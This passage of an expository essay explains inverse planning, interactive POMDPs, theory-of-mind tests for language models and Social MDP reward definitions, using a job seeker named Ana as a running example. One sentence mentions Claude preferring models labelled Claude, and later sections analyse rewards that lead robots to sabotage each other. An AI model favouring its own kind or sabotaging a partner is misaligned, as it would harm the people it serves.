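Most formal methods for inferring what people want and believe assume that people act roughly sensibly given their goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this assumption into a procedure in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning goes from a goal to actions, while inverse planning works backward from the actions to the goal that probably produced them.

The observer first gives each goal the person might have a prior probability, which is how likely that goal seems before she does anything. The observer then treats her as an agent in an MDP who pays a small cost for every step until she reaches her goal. For each goal *g* and each available action *a*, the observer calculates *C*(*a*, *g*), the cost of taking that action and then going to the goal by the shortest route. Cheap actions should be more likely, but people make detours and mistakes, so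 the model turns costs into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

*P*(*a* | *g*) = exp(−β × *C*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(−β × *C*(*a*′, *g*))

The sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 she moves at random, and when β is large she nearly always takes the shortest route. Finally, Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior:

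*P*(*g* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next action.

### Two steps at a job fair

Suppose Ana is standing in the middle of a long aisle at a job fair, with a school's stand at the left end and a warehouse company's at the right. Her agent follows her position on her phone and has to book her an interview at one of the two. Most visitors with her record have gone to the warehouse company, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for the school. She can only step left or right, each step has a penalty of 1, and β is 1.

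If she wants the school, stepping right instead of left adds two steps to her trip, because she has to undo the step right. The probability that she steps left is therefore 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²), or about 0.88. If she wants the warehouse company, the probability that she steps left is about 0.12. She takes two steps to the left.

| | School | Warehouse company |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood of each step left | 0.88 | 0.12 |
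| After the first step | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After the second step | 0.93 | 0.07 |

For the first step, the agent multiplies 0.2 by 0.88 to get 0.176 for the school, and 0.8 by 0.12 to get 0.096 for the company. Dividing 0.176 by the sum of the two gives the school a probability of 0.65. The agent should have booked the warehouse interview before she moved, but after a single step it should book the school.

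The answer depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5, which describes someone who wanders more, two steps raise the probability of the school to only 0.65. If β were negative, she would tend to walk away from what she wants, and the same steps would be evidence for the warehouse company. Nothing in her walk rules this out, so the observer has to assume that β is positive. This is the identifiability problem again.

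The method also divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If Ana is heading for an unlisted coffee machine next to the school's stand, the agent still ends up 93% sure that she wants the school.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82, and only 0.57 in a second experiment, where participants judged in hindsight which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. An agent that assumed Ana's wishes never change would probably misread her too.

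However, a much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96 in the first experiment. Its ratings differed from those based on reasoning about plans mainly in a few mazes where a wall had a gap in it, so most of the mazes could not separate the two. When the dot went round the wall, people rated the goal that the gap led to as only about half as likely as another one, because a dot heading for that goal would have taken the short cut. The crude rule ignores the earlier path, so it rated the two goals about equally.

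### When the person is mistaken

This version of inverse planning assumes that the person knows where everything is. Suppose the organisers swapped the two stands this morning, and Ana is carrying yesterday's floor plan, which shows the warehouse company on the left. If she wants the school, she will now tend to walk right, which swaps the likelihoods for the two goals. The two steps that raised the probability that she wants the school to 0.93 now lower it to less than 0.01.

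If the agent thinks she is equally likely to have the old plan or the new one, her steps don't change the probability that she wants the school, which stays at 0.2. The agent still learns how her goal and her belief are related, so if she later mentions wanting to teach, it can conclude that she probably had the new plan. The right kind of help also depends on what she believes. If she wants the warehouse company and is walking to the wrong end of the hall, the agent can help most by telling her about the swap.

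*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used scenes with food trucks to study how people infer what someone wants and believes. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although the scene contained none. A model that assumes he knows where every truck is can only treat the detour as a mistake.

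The model treats the student as an agent in a POMDP. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans sensibly given those beliefs. The observer assigns a probability to each combination of an initial belief and a set of desires, and updates these probabilities as the student walks. The table shows how well this model and three alternatives correlated with people's judgements in 73 scenes, averaged over 16 participants.

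| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, even though they include no representation of a mind. They did worse than the full model in a second experiment, where people had to work out the locations of three hidden food carts just by watching somebody search for them. The full model correlated with people's answers at 0.91 and the cues at only 0.61, even though the researchers had fitted the cues to the new task with 48 separate weights. An assistant could use the same kind of inference to learn something about the job market by watching where well-informed applicants go.

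The experiments were much simpler than Ana's life. They allowed only a short list of possible beliefs and desires. The researchers also left out five of the original 78 scenes because the behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent, though Ana will often behave that way.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Ana knows that her agent reads her messages and words them accordingly, whereas the student does not know that anyone is watching him. If she expects the agent to take "anything will do" literally and send out 200 applications, she will avoid the phrase, but if she expects it to allow for tiredness, she may type it without thinking. To interpret the message, the agent must estimate how she expects it to interpret the message.

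*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents a model for this called the interactive POMDP. An agent in an ordinary POMDP has beliefs about the physical world, while an agent in an interactive POMDP has beliefs about pairs of a world state and a model of the other agent. That model can include the other agent's abilities, reward function and beliefs, which may in turn contain a model of the first agent.

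In their example game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. A growl correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door has an expected value of about 6.7.

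The problem is harder with a second player, because whenever anyone opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again. If the other player opens a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the expected payoff of opening a door is back to −6.5. The agent therefore has to estimate whether the other player has opened a door, which depends on what that player has heard. Creaking doors are a clue, but only a 90% reliable one.

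Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit how deeply beliefs can be nested to keep the calculation finite. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on. An agent at level *l* that considers *M* candidate models at each level has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten candidates, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3. Even one POMDP is hard to solve. No efficient general method is known for plans of limited length, and no general procedure can exist for plans of unlimited length.

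*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes how nesting worsens two problems that ordinary POMDPs have: a huge space of possible beliefs, and a number of plans that grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz ease the first problem by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level, but their method does not reduce the number of plans.

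More computing power would not remove the limit altogether. An agent that reasons to a fixed depth can fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply. Allowing unlimited depth would require modeling the partner's model of the agent, which leads to a self-reference like the one in the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will stop, which no program can solve for every case. This matters less for Ana's agent than for a poker player because Ana is not trying to outwit it, and two levels are enough for it to consider how she expects it to interpret her words.

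Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow the reward function in an interactive POMDP to depend on the model of the other agent, although they expect that usually only the physical state will matter. A builder could therefore reward an agent for what Ana believes. Their 2005 definition includes the other agent's reward function in the model of that agent, which seems to conflict with Tejwani and colleagues' claim that interactive POMDPs do not let agents reason about each other's reward functions. Similar methods can estimate how far Ana trusts her agent, or whether someone is trying to help or hinder a third party, as Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) showed in *Help or Hinder*.

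### Chosen, stated, or endorsed on reflection

Inverse planning finds the goal that best explains a person's actions. The agent's builder still has to decide whether that goal should count as what the person wants.

A person's choices, stated wishes and considered preferences can each lead an AI agent to act differently. Suppose an agent is helping Ana find work. Over a month, she applies only for bookkeeping jobs and skips every teaching advert, but when the agent asks what she is looking for, she types that anything will do. She does not know that two local schools train career changers on full pay. If she knew and had time to think about it, she would want to teach. An agent that follows her choices would send her more bookkeeping adverts, one that follows her words might send her a warehouse job, and one that follows what she would endorse on reflection would tell her about the schools.

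Ana's choices are good evidence of what she wants because they take more effort than words. She spends an evening on a job application but only a second typing "anything will do". Her choices also accumulate without her having to explain them. But they only show what she prefers among the options she thought she had. Ana skips the teaching adverts because she believes no school would hire her, and a model that includes this belief, as the food-truck model could, will not treat the skipped adverts as evidence against teaching. Including her beliefs does not help with choices she regrets, such as spending evenings scrolling through her phone, so the builder has to decide which of her actions are mistakes.

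A person's words have an authority that her behaviour lacks, because she can use them to forbid things, correct a wrong guess, or ask for something nobody has offered her yet. If the agent overrides them, she can fairly complain. But people leave a lot unsaid, and what they do say depends on their mood and on who is listening.

What Ana would endorse on reflection seems closest to what a good friend would try to help her get, since she would disown a wish that rested on a factual mistake. But nobody can observe what she would endorse. The agent has to imagine a calmer and better-informed Ana, and it can easily attribute to her its maker's opinions about what sensible people want. What she would endorse may also depend on which facts she hears first. And she is entitled to take the warehouse job without reflecting on it at all.

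This last idea is probably safest for deciding what to tell Ana. The agent mentions the two schools, and if she then says she wants to apply, it can act on that. It can use her choices to fill in details she would find tedious to spell out, like how far she is willing to travel. What she says still takes priority over what the agent infers, which seems right when the agent cannot check its picture of the reflective Ana.

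Inferring what someone wants also means asking questions, which interrupt people. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has to separate lasting preferences from temporary constraints and decide when it needs clarification. The job fair example shows how such a decision could work. Suppose the right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and Ana would answer accurately. Asking is then worth 0.2 before she moves, 0.35 after her first step and 0.07 after her second. If interrupting her reduces that value by 0.3, the agent should ask only after her first step.

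### What language models can infer

A language model can read Ana's messages, unlike any of the maze models. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others think and want, and to predict their behaviour from it. Researchers usually test it in language models with short stories. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Language models do very well on such questions. In 2025, Street and colleagues reported that language models had reached adult human performance even on nested questions about what one character thinks another believes.

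Acting on an inference about what someone wants or believes is harder than answering a question about it. A model might correctly answer that Ana has not heard about the swapped stands, then send her a message that makes sense only if she has.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words in a random order, and they have to pick the same word without communicating. Each profession has one word that suits it, a third word fits both more loosely, and the fourth is a common word with no link to either. For a sailor and a baker, the words might be "anchor", "flour", "salt" and "time". Both players always know how much the other has been told.

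The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models. They varied who knew the partner's profession and counted how often both players chose the word that good reasoning would lead to.

| Who knows the partner's profession | Best word | Most models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | salt | less than half of games | nearly all |
| Only the sailor | flour | about 20–30% | nearly all |
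| Neither player | time | 10–30% with a hint, almost none without | also struggled without a hint |

The hint was an instruction to think about who the other player was and what that player knew before choosing. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word about 6% of the time, so most models did better than chance, but not by much. When only the sailor knew, the usual mistake was for the sailor to choose "anchor" or "salt", although the baker could not know that a sailor was playing. In their written reasoning, the models often confused what one player knew with what both knew.

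This error would hurt Ana, because a helper that assumes she knows what it knows will leave out what she needs to hear. The comparison between models calls for more caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best results but also wrote the scenarios and judged the written reasoning. Its judging could not affect whether two words matched, but its own word associations may have made the scenarios easier for it. It was also the only large frontier model in the test, so the results are little evidence about other companies' strongest models. Playing with a copy of oneself is also easier than playing with a stranger.

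Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* whether raising a model's scores on theory-of-mind stories makes it more useful. They applied four techniques that raise such scores, two based on prompts and two on further training, to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models in simulated conversations with users. None of the techniques brought a statistically significant improvement on tasks such as maths, coding and document editing. In one set of questions, the overall score changed by between −1.76 and +0.25 points.

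Emotional-support conversations went somewhat better. GPT-4o improved on every dimension measured, but the best overall gain on one of the two benchmarks was only 0.21 points, with top scores around 7.5. The trained versions of Llama got worse on safety and ethics. In a study with 100 people, the improvements were often too small for users to notice.

The lack of improvement on maths questions is not very surprising, since both base models are old and the answer to a maths question hardly depends on the user's state of mind. The support conversations are a fairer test, and they suggest that some of the skill carries over, but much less than one would expect from the story scores. Newer benchmarks move further from stories. *EnactToM* (2026) tests theory of mind in embodied agents, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can bring about beliefs in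 others through planning and action.

### Passing by shortcuts

Critics argue that a model can pass the story tests without reasoning about minds. Its training data contains many variants of the Sally-Anne story, and the task's structure or wording may give away the answer. The title of a 2024 paper by Shapira and colleagues refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. If the critics are right, a high score gives little reason to expect good judgement about Ana, whose situation doesn't resemble a familiar story.

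Defenders of the tests can reply that people might also be using shortcuts. The rule about the dot's last movement predicted human ratings almost as well as full inverse planning did, yet nobody concludes that people cannot reason about goals. The best evidence on whether people were using the shortcut came from the few mazes where it gave a different answer from inverse planning. Test designers can also write stories in which a shortcut and an inference about someone's mind lead to different answers, and some already generate new stories adversarially so that models cannot rely on memory.

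Failures are also ambiguous. Some models in the word game did better after a hint to think about the other player, so they apparently had some ability that they did not use unprompted. Still, the reply defends the method more than the existing scores, and an ability that appears only after a hint is of little use to Ana unless her agent's builder includes one.

Mirsky and colleagues accept that language models succeed on many of these tests, but point out that the results still vary with the wording of the task. They add that a model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions but then fail to keep to it, or fail to revise it when new evidence arrives. They propose combining language models with the older methods. The language model would suggest interpretations of what a person says and does, and a separate, explicit record would store each interpretation with its evidence, uncertainty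 and history.

Ana's record might state that she probably wants to teach, based on two steps at a job fair and a remark in March, and that she has skipped every teaching advert since. If she later opens one, the agent can identify which entry to change. Ana could also read the record and delete anything that is wrong. But the record still depends on the language model interpreting her words correctly, and a misread remark would look as reliable as the other entries.

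## Rewards that refer to another agent's goals

An agent that can estimate what another agent wants can be rewarded when that agent gets it. It can then help in whatever way the situation allows, without being given a list of helpful actions. Ullman and colleagues used this idea in *Help or Hinder*, and Tejwani and colleagues later extended it to competition, coercion and exchange.

### Helping as a reward for someone else's success

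Ullman and colleagues put two agents in a small maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wants to reach one of these, and about 40% of its moves fail. The large agent's moves never fail, and it can push the small agent or a boulder by walking into it. Sometimes it wants the flower or the tree for itself. Otherwise it wants to help or hinder the small agent, and its reward at each step is:

reward = ρ × (expected reward of the small agent) − (cost of the large agent's own action)

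The large agent calculates the expected reward from its model of how the small agent plans. The social preference weight ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The small agent's reward includes a penalty for each step it takes, so a helper also gains by saving it steps. Suppose a boulder makes the small agent's route two steps longer, each step subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent taking it, and the large agent needs three steps to push the boulder away. If the flower gives the same reward whenever the small agent arrives, and standing still has no penalty, clearing the path adds 2ρ − 3 to the helper's reward, so the helper should do it only if ρ is above 1.5.

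Twenty adults watched 24 scenes, each cut off at several points, and judged what the large agent wanted. The planning model's probabilities correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A model fitted to ten movement cues, such as the distance between the agents, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. The cue model did better than the planning model when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. Movement cues are a poor guide to social goals because the same push can help or hinder, depending on where the small agent wants to go.

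The formula leaves out some of what people call help. In one scene, the small agent was already at the entrance to the room it wanted, and the large agent gave it a one-step push before walking off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was nearly there and a helper could have saved its energy. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with a goal they think will probably fail, whereas the helper in their model acts only if it sees some chance of a worthwhile result.

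In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used experiments with ten-month-olds and a Bayesian model to argue that infants evaluate helpers by the helpers' mental states.

### The Social MDP

The small agent in the maze ignores other agents' goals, which keeps the large agent's task manageable. If both agents are social, each one's reward depends on the other's, so the definition is circular. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) avoids this circularity by using levels of reasoning, much as interactive POMDPs do for beliefs about beliefs.

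An agent at level 0 has only a physical goal and solves an ordinary MDP. An agent at level 1 can have a social goal too, but it assumes that the other agent is at level 0. An agent at level 2 assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. The calculation ends in an ordinary MDP however many levels the builder chooses. Tejwani and colleagues call this construction a Social MDP.

Their first version could express only helping and hindering, because a single coefficient multiplied the other agent's reward. The extended version has a more flexible social term:

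reward of *i* = *r*(*g*ᵢ) + ξᵢⱼ − *c*(*a*ᵢ)

This subtracts the cost of the action, *c*(*a*ᵢ), from the physical and social rewards. The social term ξᵢⱼ can now depend on *i*'s own goal, on *j*'s estimated physical goal, and on how *i* thinks *j* intends to treat it.

The experiments use a yellow robot and a red one. Suppose Yellow reasons at level 2. It starts by treating all of Red's possible physical and social goals as equally likely, and works out how a level-1 Red would act for each combination. When Red moves, Yellow updates these probabilities by inverse planning. It then uses the updated probabilities to calculate its own reward and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. If Yellow decides halfway through that Red is a rival, Yellow's reward changes.

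At level 2, an agent can help someone whose goal is to help a third party. Tejwani and colleagues think this has no counterpart in economics. They describe level 1 as mathematically equivalent to Levine's model of altruism and spite, but that seems right only when Levine's λ is 0. Otherwise, the weight Levine's model puts on a partner's payoff depends on the partner's altruism, which a level-1 agent ignores.

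### Five interactions and their rewards

The five interactions come from microsociology, the study of face-to-face behaviour. According to one proposal in that field, people build all their social behaviour from cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. Tejwani and colleagues define a social term in the reward for each interaction. In the table, "Red's goal" is the reward for Red's physical goal alone, and "Red's whole reward" also includes Red's own social term.

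| Yellow wants to | Social term at level 1 | Social term at level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | plus Red's goal | plus Red's whole reward |
| Be in conflict | minus Red's goal | minus Red's whole reward |
| Compete | minus Red's goal | plus Red's whole reward if Red wants to cooperate or exchange; minus it if Red wants conflict or competition; if Red wants to coerce, plus when both have the same physical goal and minus otherwise |
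| Coerce | Yellow's own goal, a second time | Yellow's own goal a second time, plus Red's whole reward if Red wants to cooperate or exchange, or minus it if Red wants conflict, coercion or competition (if Red competes for the same physical goal, only plus Red's whole reward) |
| Exchange | impossible | a small number *n* times Red's goal, plus Red's whole reward, but only if Red wants to exchange too |

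Yellow can cooperate or conflict with Red whatever Red intends, because Yellow always adds Red's reward when cooperating and always subtracts it when in conflict. The formulas for the other interactions depend on Red's intentions. Tejwani and colleagues argue that competing with someone who wants to cooperate is very different from competing with someone who wants to stop you. Coercion varies in a similar way. Exchange needs two willing parties, so no reward function for Yellow can bring it about if Red refuses.

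At level 1, some of these distinctions disappear. Competition and conflict have the same formula, so a level-1 agent behaves the same way under either instruction. The formula for coercion doesn't refer to Red. It counts Yellow's own goal twice, so Yellow is willing to walk further to reach it. Level-1 coercion is therefore not a social goal under the definition that a social goal depends on another agent.

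The formula for exchange is also odd. Tejwani and colleagues keep *n* small so that each agent helps the other only weakly. But Red's whole reward already contains Red's goal with a weight of 1, so Yellow gives that goal a weight of at least 1 + *n*. Yellow's own goal has a weight of 1 before Red's regard for Yellow is included. A level-2 Yellow also needs to know what a level-1 Red would gain from exchanging, which the table doesn't define.

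### What happens when the rewards refer to each other

What a level-2 agent is rewarded for can be derived from the published definitions. This derivation ignores action costs and assumes that Yellow estimates Red's goals correctly. Let *Y* be the reward for Yellow's physical goal and *R* the reward for Red's.

Yellow first calculates the reward of a level-1 Red. If Red wants to cooperate, it adds Yellow's goal to its own and gets *R* + *Y*. If Red wants conflict, it gets *R* − *Y*. Now suppose that Yellow wants to cooperate, so it adds Red's whole reward to *Y*:

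- With a cooperative Red, Yellow gets *Y* + (*R* + *Y*) = 2*Y* + *R*.
- With a Red bent on conflict, Yellow gets *Y* + (*R* − *Y*) = *R*.

When two agents cooperate, each reinforces the other's goal. Yellow wants Red to succeed, and since part of Red's success is that Yellow reaches its goal, Yellow's own goal counts double. But if Yellow wants Red to succeed and Red is hostile, Yellow takes on everything Red wants, including Red's wish that Yellow fail. This exactly cancels Yellow's wish to reach its own goal, so Yellow works only towards Red's other goals.

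Few people would call this cooperation. People who cooperate with a difficult colleague usually share the colleague's aim of finishing the project, but not the colleague's wish to see them fail. The definition doesn't make this distinction because it includes the other agent's whole reward. Surprisingly, a less sophisticated Yellow does better. At level 1 it doesn't consider that Red might be hostile, so it adds only Red's physical goal and gets *Y* + *R*, which still includes its own goal.

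The same calculation gives the rest of the table when the robots have different physical goals. A competitive Red has the same reward as a Red that wants conflict, so the table has no separate column for competition.

| Yellow wants to | Red cooperates | Red wants conflict | Red coerces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2*Y* + *R* | *R* | *Y* + 2*R* |
| Be in conflict | −*R* | 2*Y* − *R* | *Y* − 2*R* |
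| Compete | 2*Y* + *R* | 2*Y* − *R* | *Y* − 2*R* |
| Coerce | 3*Y* + *R* | 3*Y* − *R* | 2*Y* − 2*R* |

Yellow also loses its own goal if it wants conflict with a cooperative Red. Red would be pleased if Yellow succeeded, so Yellow has a reason to fail in order to make Red miserable. Some people behave this way, but it would be a strange default for a robot.

The row for competition matches the row for cooperation when Red is cooperative, and otherwise matches the row for conflict. Competition therefore has no reward of its own, so an observer who knew exactly what Yellow was maximising couldn't tell that Yellow was competing.

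A builder could avoid the cancellation by bringing back the coefficient from the first version. If Yellow gives a weight *w* to Red's whole reward and Red gives a weight *v* to Yellow's goal, Yellow's reward is (1 + *wv*)*Y* + *wR*. When *v* = −1, Yellow's goal has a weight of 0 if *w* = 1, as before, and 1/2 if *w* = 1/2. But if Red is more hostile, with *v* = −3, then even with *w* = 1/2 Yellow's goal has a weight of −1/2, and Yellow works against it. Adding only the part of Red's reward that concerns Red's own goal is safer, because Red's hostility then cannot change the weight Yellow gives its own goal.

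*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates each agent's intrinsic reward, which is what it wants for itself, from an altruism weight between −1 and 1, and infers both from behaviour. The method assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others. Claude's preference for models labelled Claude suggests that the second assumption would often be wrong for language models.

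### Two robots in a grid

Tejwani and colleagues tested the extended model on a 10-by-10 grid containing a construction site, a tree, an axe, a log and a water bucket. Each robot's physical goal is to get an object to the site or the tree. The robots can have the same physical goal or different ones, and each can have one of the five social goals or none, which makes 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 scenarios.

In one of the exchange scenarios, Yellow wants the axe but is nearer to the log, while Red wants the log but is nearer to the axe. Each robot has to notice that a swap would save effort, then start one to find out whether the other is willing. If both are willing, they carry the objects to a meeting point, swap them, and continue to their own destinations. If either refuses, both should give up and fetch what they want themselves. The model's most impressive result is that the robots worked out this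 sequence from the reward function, with no training examples of exchange and no built-in concept of it.

Twelve people recruited online watched a video of each scenario, with Yellow reasoning at level 2. After every action, they rated their confidence that they were seeing each kind of interaction. The table shows how often their final top choice, and that of three models, matched the social goal the researchers had given the robot.

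| Interaction | People | Social MDP | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 93% | 85% | 76% | 46% |
| Conflict | 95% | 85% | 78% | 43% |
| Competition | 62% | 47% | 26% | 13% |
| Coercion | 72% | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| Exchange | 88% | 81% | 20% | 8% |
| Overall | 82% | 73% | 46% | 25% |

People's 82% accuracy is the most informative result. The correct answers came from the program, so the figure measures how often the robots' behaviour looked to people like the interaction it was labelled as, and it usually did. People and the Social MDP were both least accurate on competition. The missing reward for competition would explain this, because a robot that competes with a cooperator has exactly the same goals as a cooperating robot. In one scenario, people also recognised that the robots weren't interacting, while the model assigned a probability of about 60%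 to competition.

The Social MDP's 73% is less impressive than it looks, because the model had produced the videos it was tested on and so already had the right definitions and the right account of how the robots plan. The inverse planning model came from *Help or Hinder* and could represent only helping and hindering. It was about 7 points behind the Social MDP on average on cooperation and conflict, and about 40 points behind on the other three interactions, which it couldn't represent. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from the Social MDP's ability to represent more kinds of interaction. The experiment can't show that its definitions of those interactions fit behaviour it didn't generate.

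Twelve raters is also a small sample, and a grid with two robots and three objects offers few chances for misunderstanding. Raters had to choose from a short list of labels, so a robot's behavior only had to look more like coercion than like the other options to be labeled coercion.

### Is that really coercion?

Under these definitions, a coercive robot gives extra weight to its own goal and adds or subtracts the other agent's reward. If the other agent is cooperative, the coercive robot's reward is 3*Y* + *R*, where *Y* is its own goal and *R* is the other agent's. The coercive robot therefore gains when the other agent achieves its goal, so the definition fits a pushy partner better than a blackmailer.

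Philosophical accounts of coercion usually centre on threats, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes coercion as often involving a threat to make someone worse off in something they value. In one of its examples, as job openings move online, firms could demand sensitive personal information before letting job seekers like Ana see them. A Social MDP could easily class this as an exchange, since the firm gets data and Ana gets access. Calling it coercion requires specifying what she could reasonably have expected without handing over the data, which the formula does not include.

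A threat also has a conditional form. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes labelled examples to help a language model recognise one. In these examples, someone who burns their money in front of you isn't threatening you, but someone who will burn it unless you obey is. The labels are not perfectly consistent, because an unconditional vow to make someone suffer is also labelled a coercive threat.

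Exchange emerged from planning in the Social MDP, but threats seem unable to do so at level 2. A threat works only if the victim expects the other side to carry it out. Level-2 Yellow believes that Red is at level 1, and a level-1 Red expects Yellow to pursue only its physical goal, so Yellow has no reason to think Red would take a threat seriously. At level 3, Red could anticipate punishment, so threats become possible in principle. But Yellow's reward would be the same whether it got its way by threatening Red, trading with it or shoving it aside, and people care a great deal about which of these happened.

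### Help that depends on the goal

An agent set to cooperate in a Social MDP helps the other agent with everything, even causing harm. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Linear Combinations of Grounded Social Interactions with Linear Social MDPs* (2023), call this an unreasonable limitation for real applications. They instead attach each social goal to one of the other agent's physical goals. For example, a robot could help someone get dressed, stop them from falling, and be happy to exchange stories in the meantime.

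The robot weights each social term by the probability that the other agent is pursuing the corresponding goal. Suppose Ana's agent should help her write applications but obstruct her if she writes a false complaint about Ben. If it estimates a 90% chance that she is writing an application and a 10% chance that she is writing the complaint, its social term is 0.9 times the reward for helping with the application, minus 0.1 times her reward for the complaint. The agent updates these probabilities as she types, which changes how strongly it is rewarded for helping her.

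This is a clear improvement, but the builder must specify in advance which of Ana's goals deserve help, and the agent gets no social reward for any others. The agent's behavior also depends on interpreting her correctly, so if it takes an honest complaint for a false one, it will obstruct her without detecting the mistake.

Twelve new raters watched videos from 180 scenarios after seeing examples of each interaction. They identified coercion 81% of the time, competition 68% and exchange 67%, with chance at 20%. Accuracy was higher than in the earlier experiment for coercion and lower for exchange. The raters may have learned from the examples what the researchers meant by the words, so the higher score for coercion is little evidence that the formula matches ordinary usage.

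In another demonstration, the researchers kept the starting positions and goals fixed and changed only the levels of reasoning. With Yellow at level 1 and Red at level 0, Yellow hurried the water away to compete with Red. One level higher, Yellow recognised that Red could cooperate, and they worked together. One level higher still, there was more cooperation but also more conflict towards the end. The levels of reasoning therefore affected how well the robots got along, even though their goals stayed the same. Tejwani and colleagues don't know which level corresponds to human reasoning.

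Computing time also limits how high the level can be. On a workstation with a powerful graphics card, solving one of these tiny worlds took about 40 seconds at level 1 and about ten minutes at level 3.

The researchers acknowledge that their robots can't give some kinds of help. Each robot sees the whole physical world, so none can help another by telling it where something is. At the job fair, such a helper could steer Ana towards the school's stand but couldn't tell her that the organisers had moved it. The model also treats goals as fixed, so a robot can't help someone by changing their mind, and it leaves out conventions, such as whom one may touch.

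### Rivalry without ill will

Some of the same researchers have since defined competition differently. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations of two simple shapes that move, push objects and collide. In their scheme, two agents compete when they have conflicting goals about the same object, such as when each wants the only blue disc in a different corner. Two agents are opposed when one aims to keep the other from its goal.

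This definition distinguishes competition from conflict, which requires a negative weight on the other's payoff. When Ana and Ben apply for the same post, only one of them can get it, so they compete even if they wish each other well. The scarcity of posts is enough to make Ana's agent compete, even if it puts no negative weight on Ben's payoff.

Ying and colleagues' model, SIMPLE, estimates the agents' goals, strength and attitudes to each other, simulates what would happen, and keeps the estimates that best reproduce the video. Two hundred people judged 100 of the videos, with 20 people judging each one. They identified the agents' goals 78% of the time and whether the relation was friendly, neutral or adversarial 89% of the time. SIMPLE did about as well, except at identifying goals in videos where the agents competed, where it scored 59% and people scored 76%. It often mistook a competing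 agent for one whose goal was to hinder the other.

That error could do harm if an agent acts on its judgement. A level-2 Yellow that wants to compete adds Red's reward if it thinks Red is cooperative and subtracts it if it thinks Red wants conflict. If Yellow mistakes a Red that is only competing for one that wants conflict, it will start sabotaging Red, and a Red that correctly infers Yellow's goal will have good reason to sabotage Yellow in return.

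Models that relied on visual patterns did worse. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations, misjudged the relation in every video of agents competing, apparently because a tug-of-war over a disc looks like two agents carrying it together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model since replaced by newer ones, also did poorly on these videos. Ying and colleagues found that people rated the animated agents' behaviour nearly as human-like as that of agents controlled by real players, which makes the animations more credible than most. However, the agents are still flat shapes. SIMPLE is also slow because it simulates every guess.

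*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) also starts from the overlap between agents' goals. An agent gets noisy cues about its teammates' goals and has to decide when to pursue a goal that requires a partner and when to work alone. It has no assigned social goal such as "cooperate". By assumption, however, goals that require cooperation always give higher rewards, which removes much of the incentive to work alone.

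### Rewards learned in training

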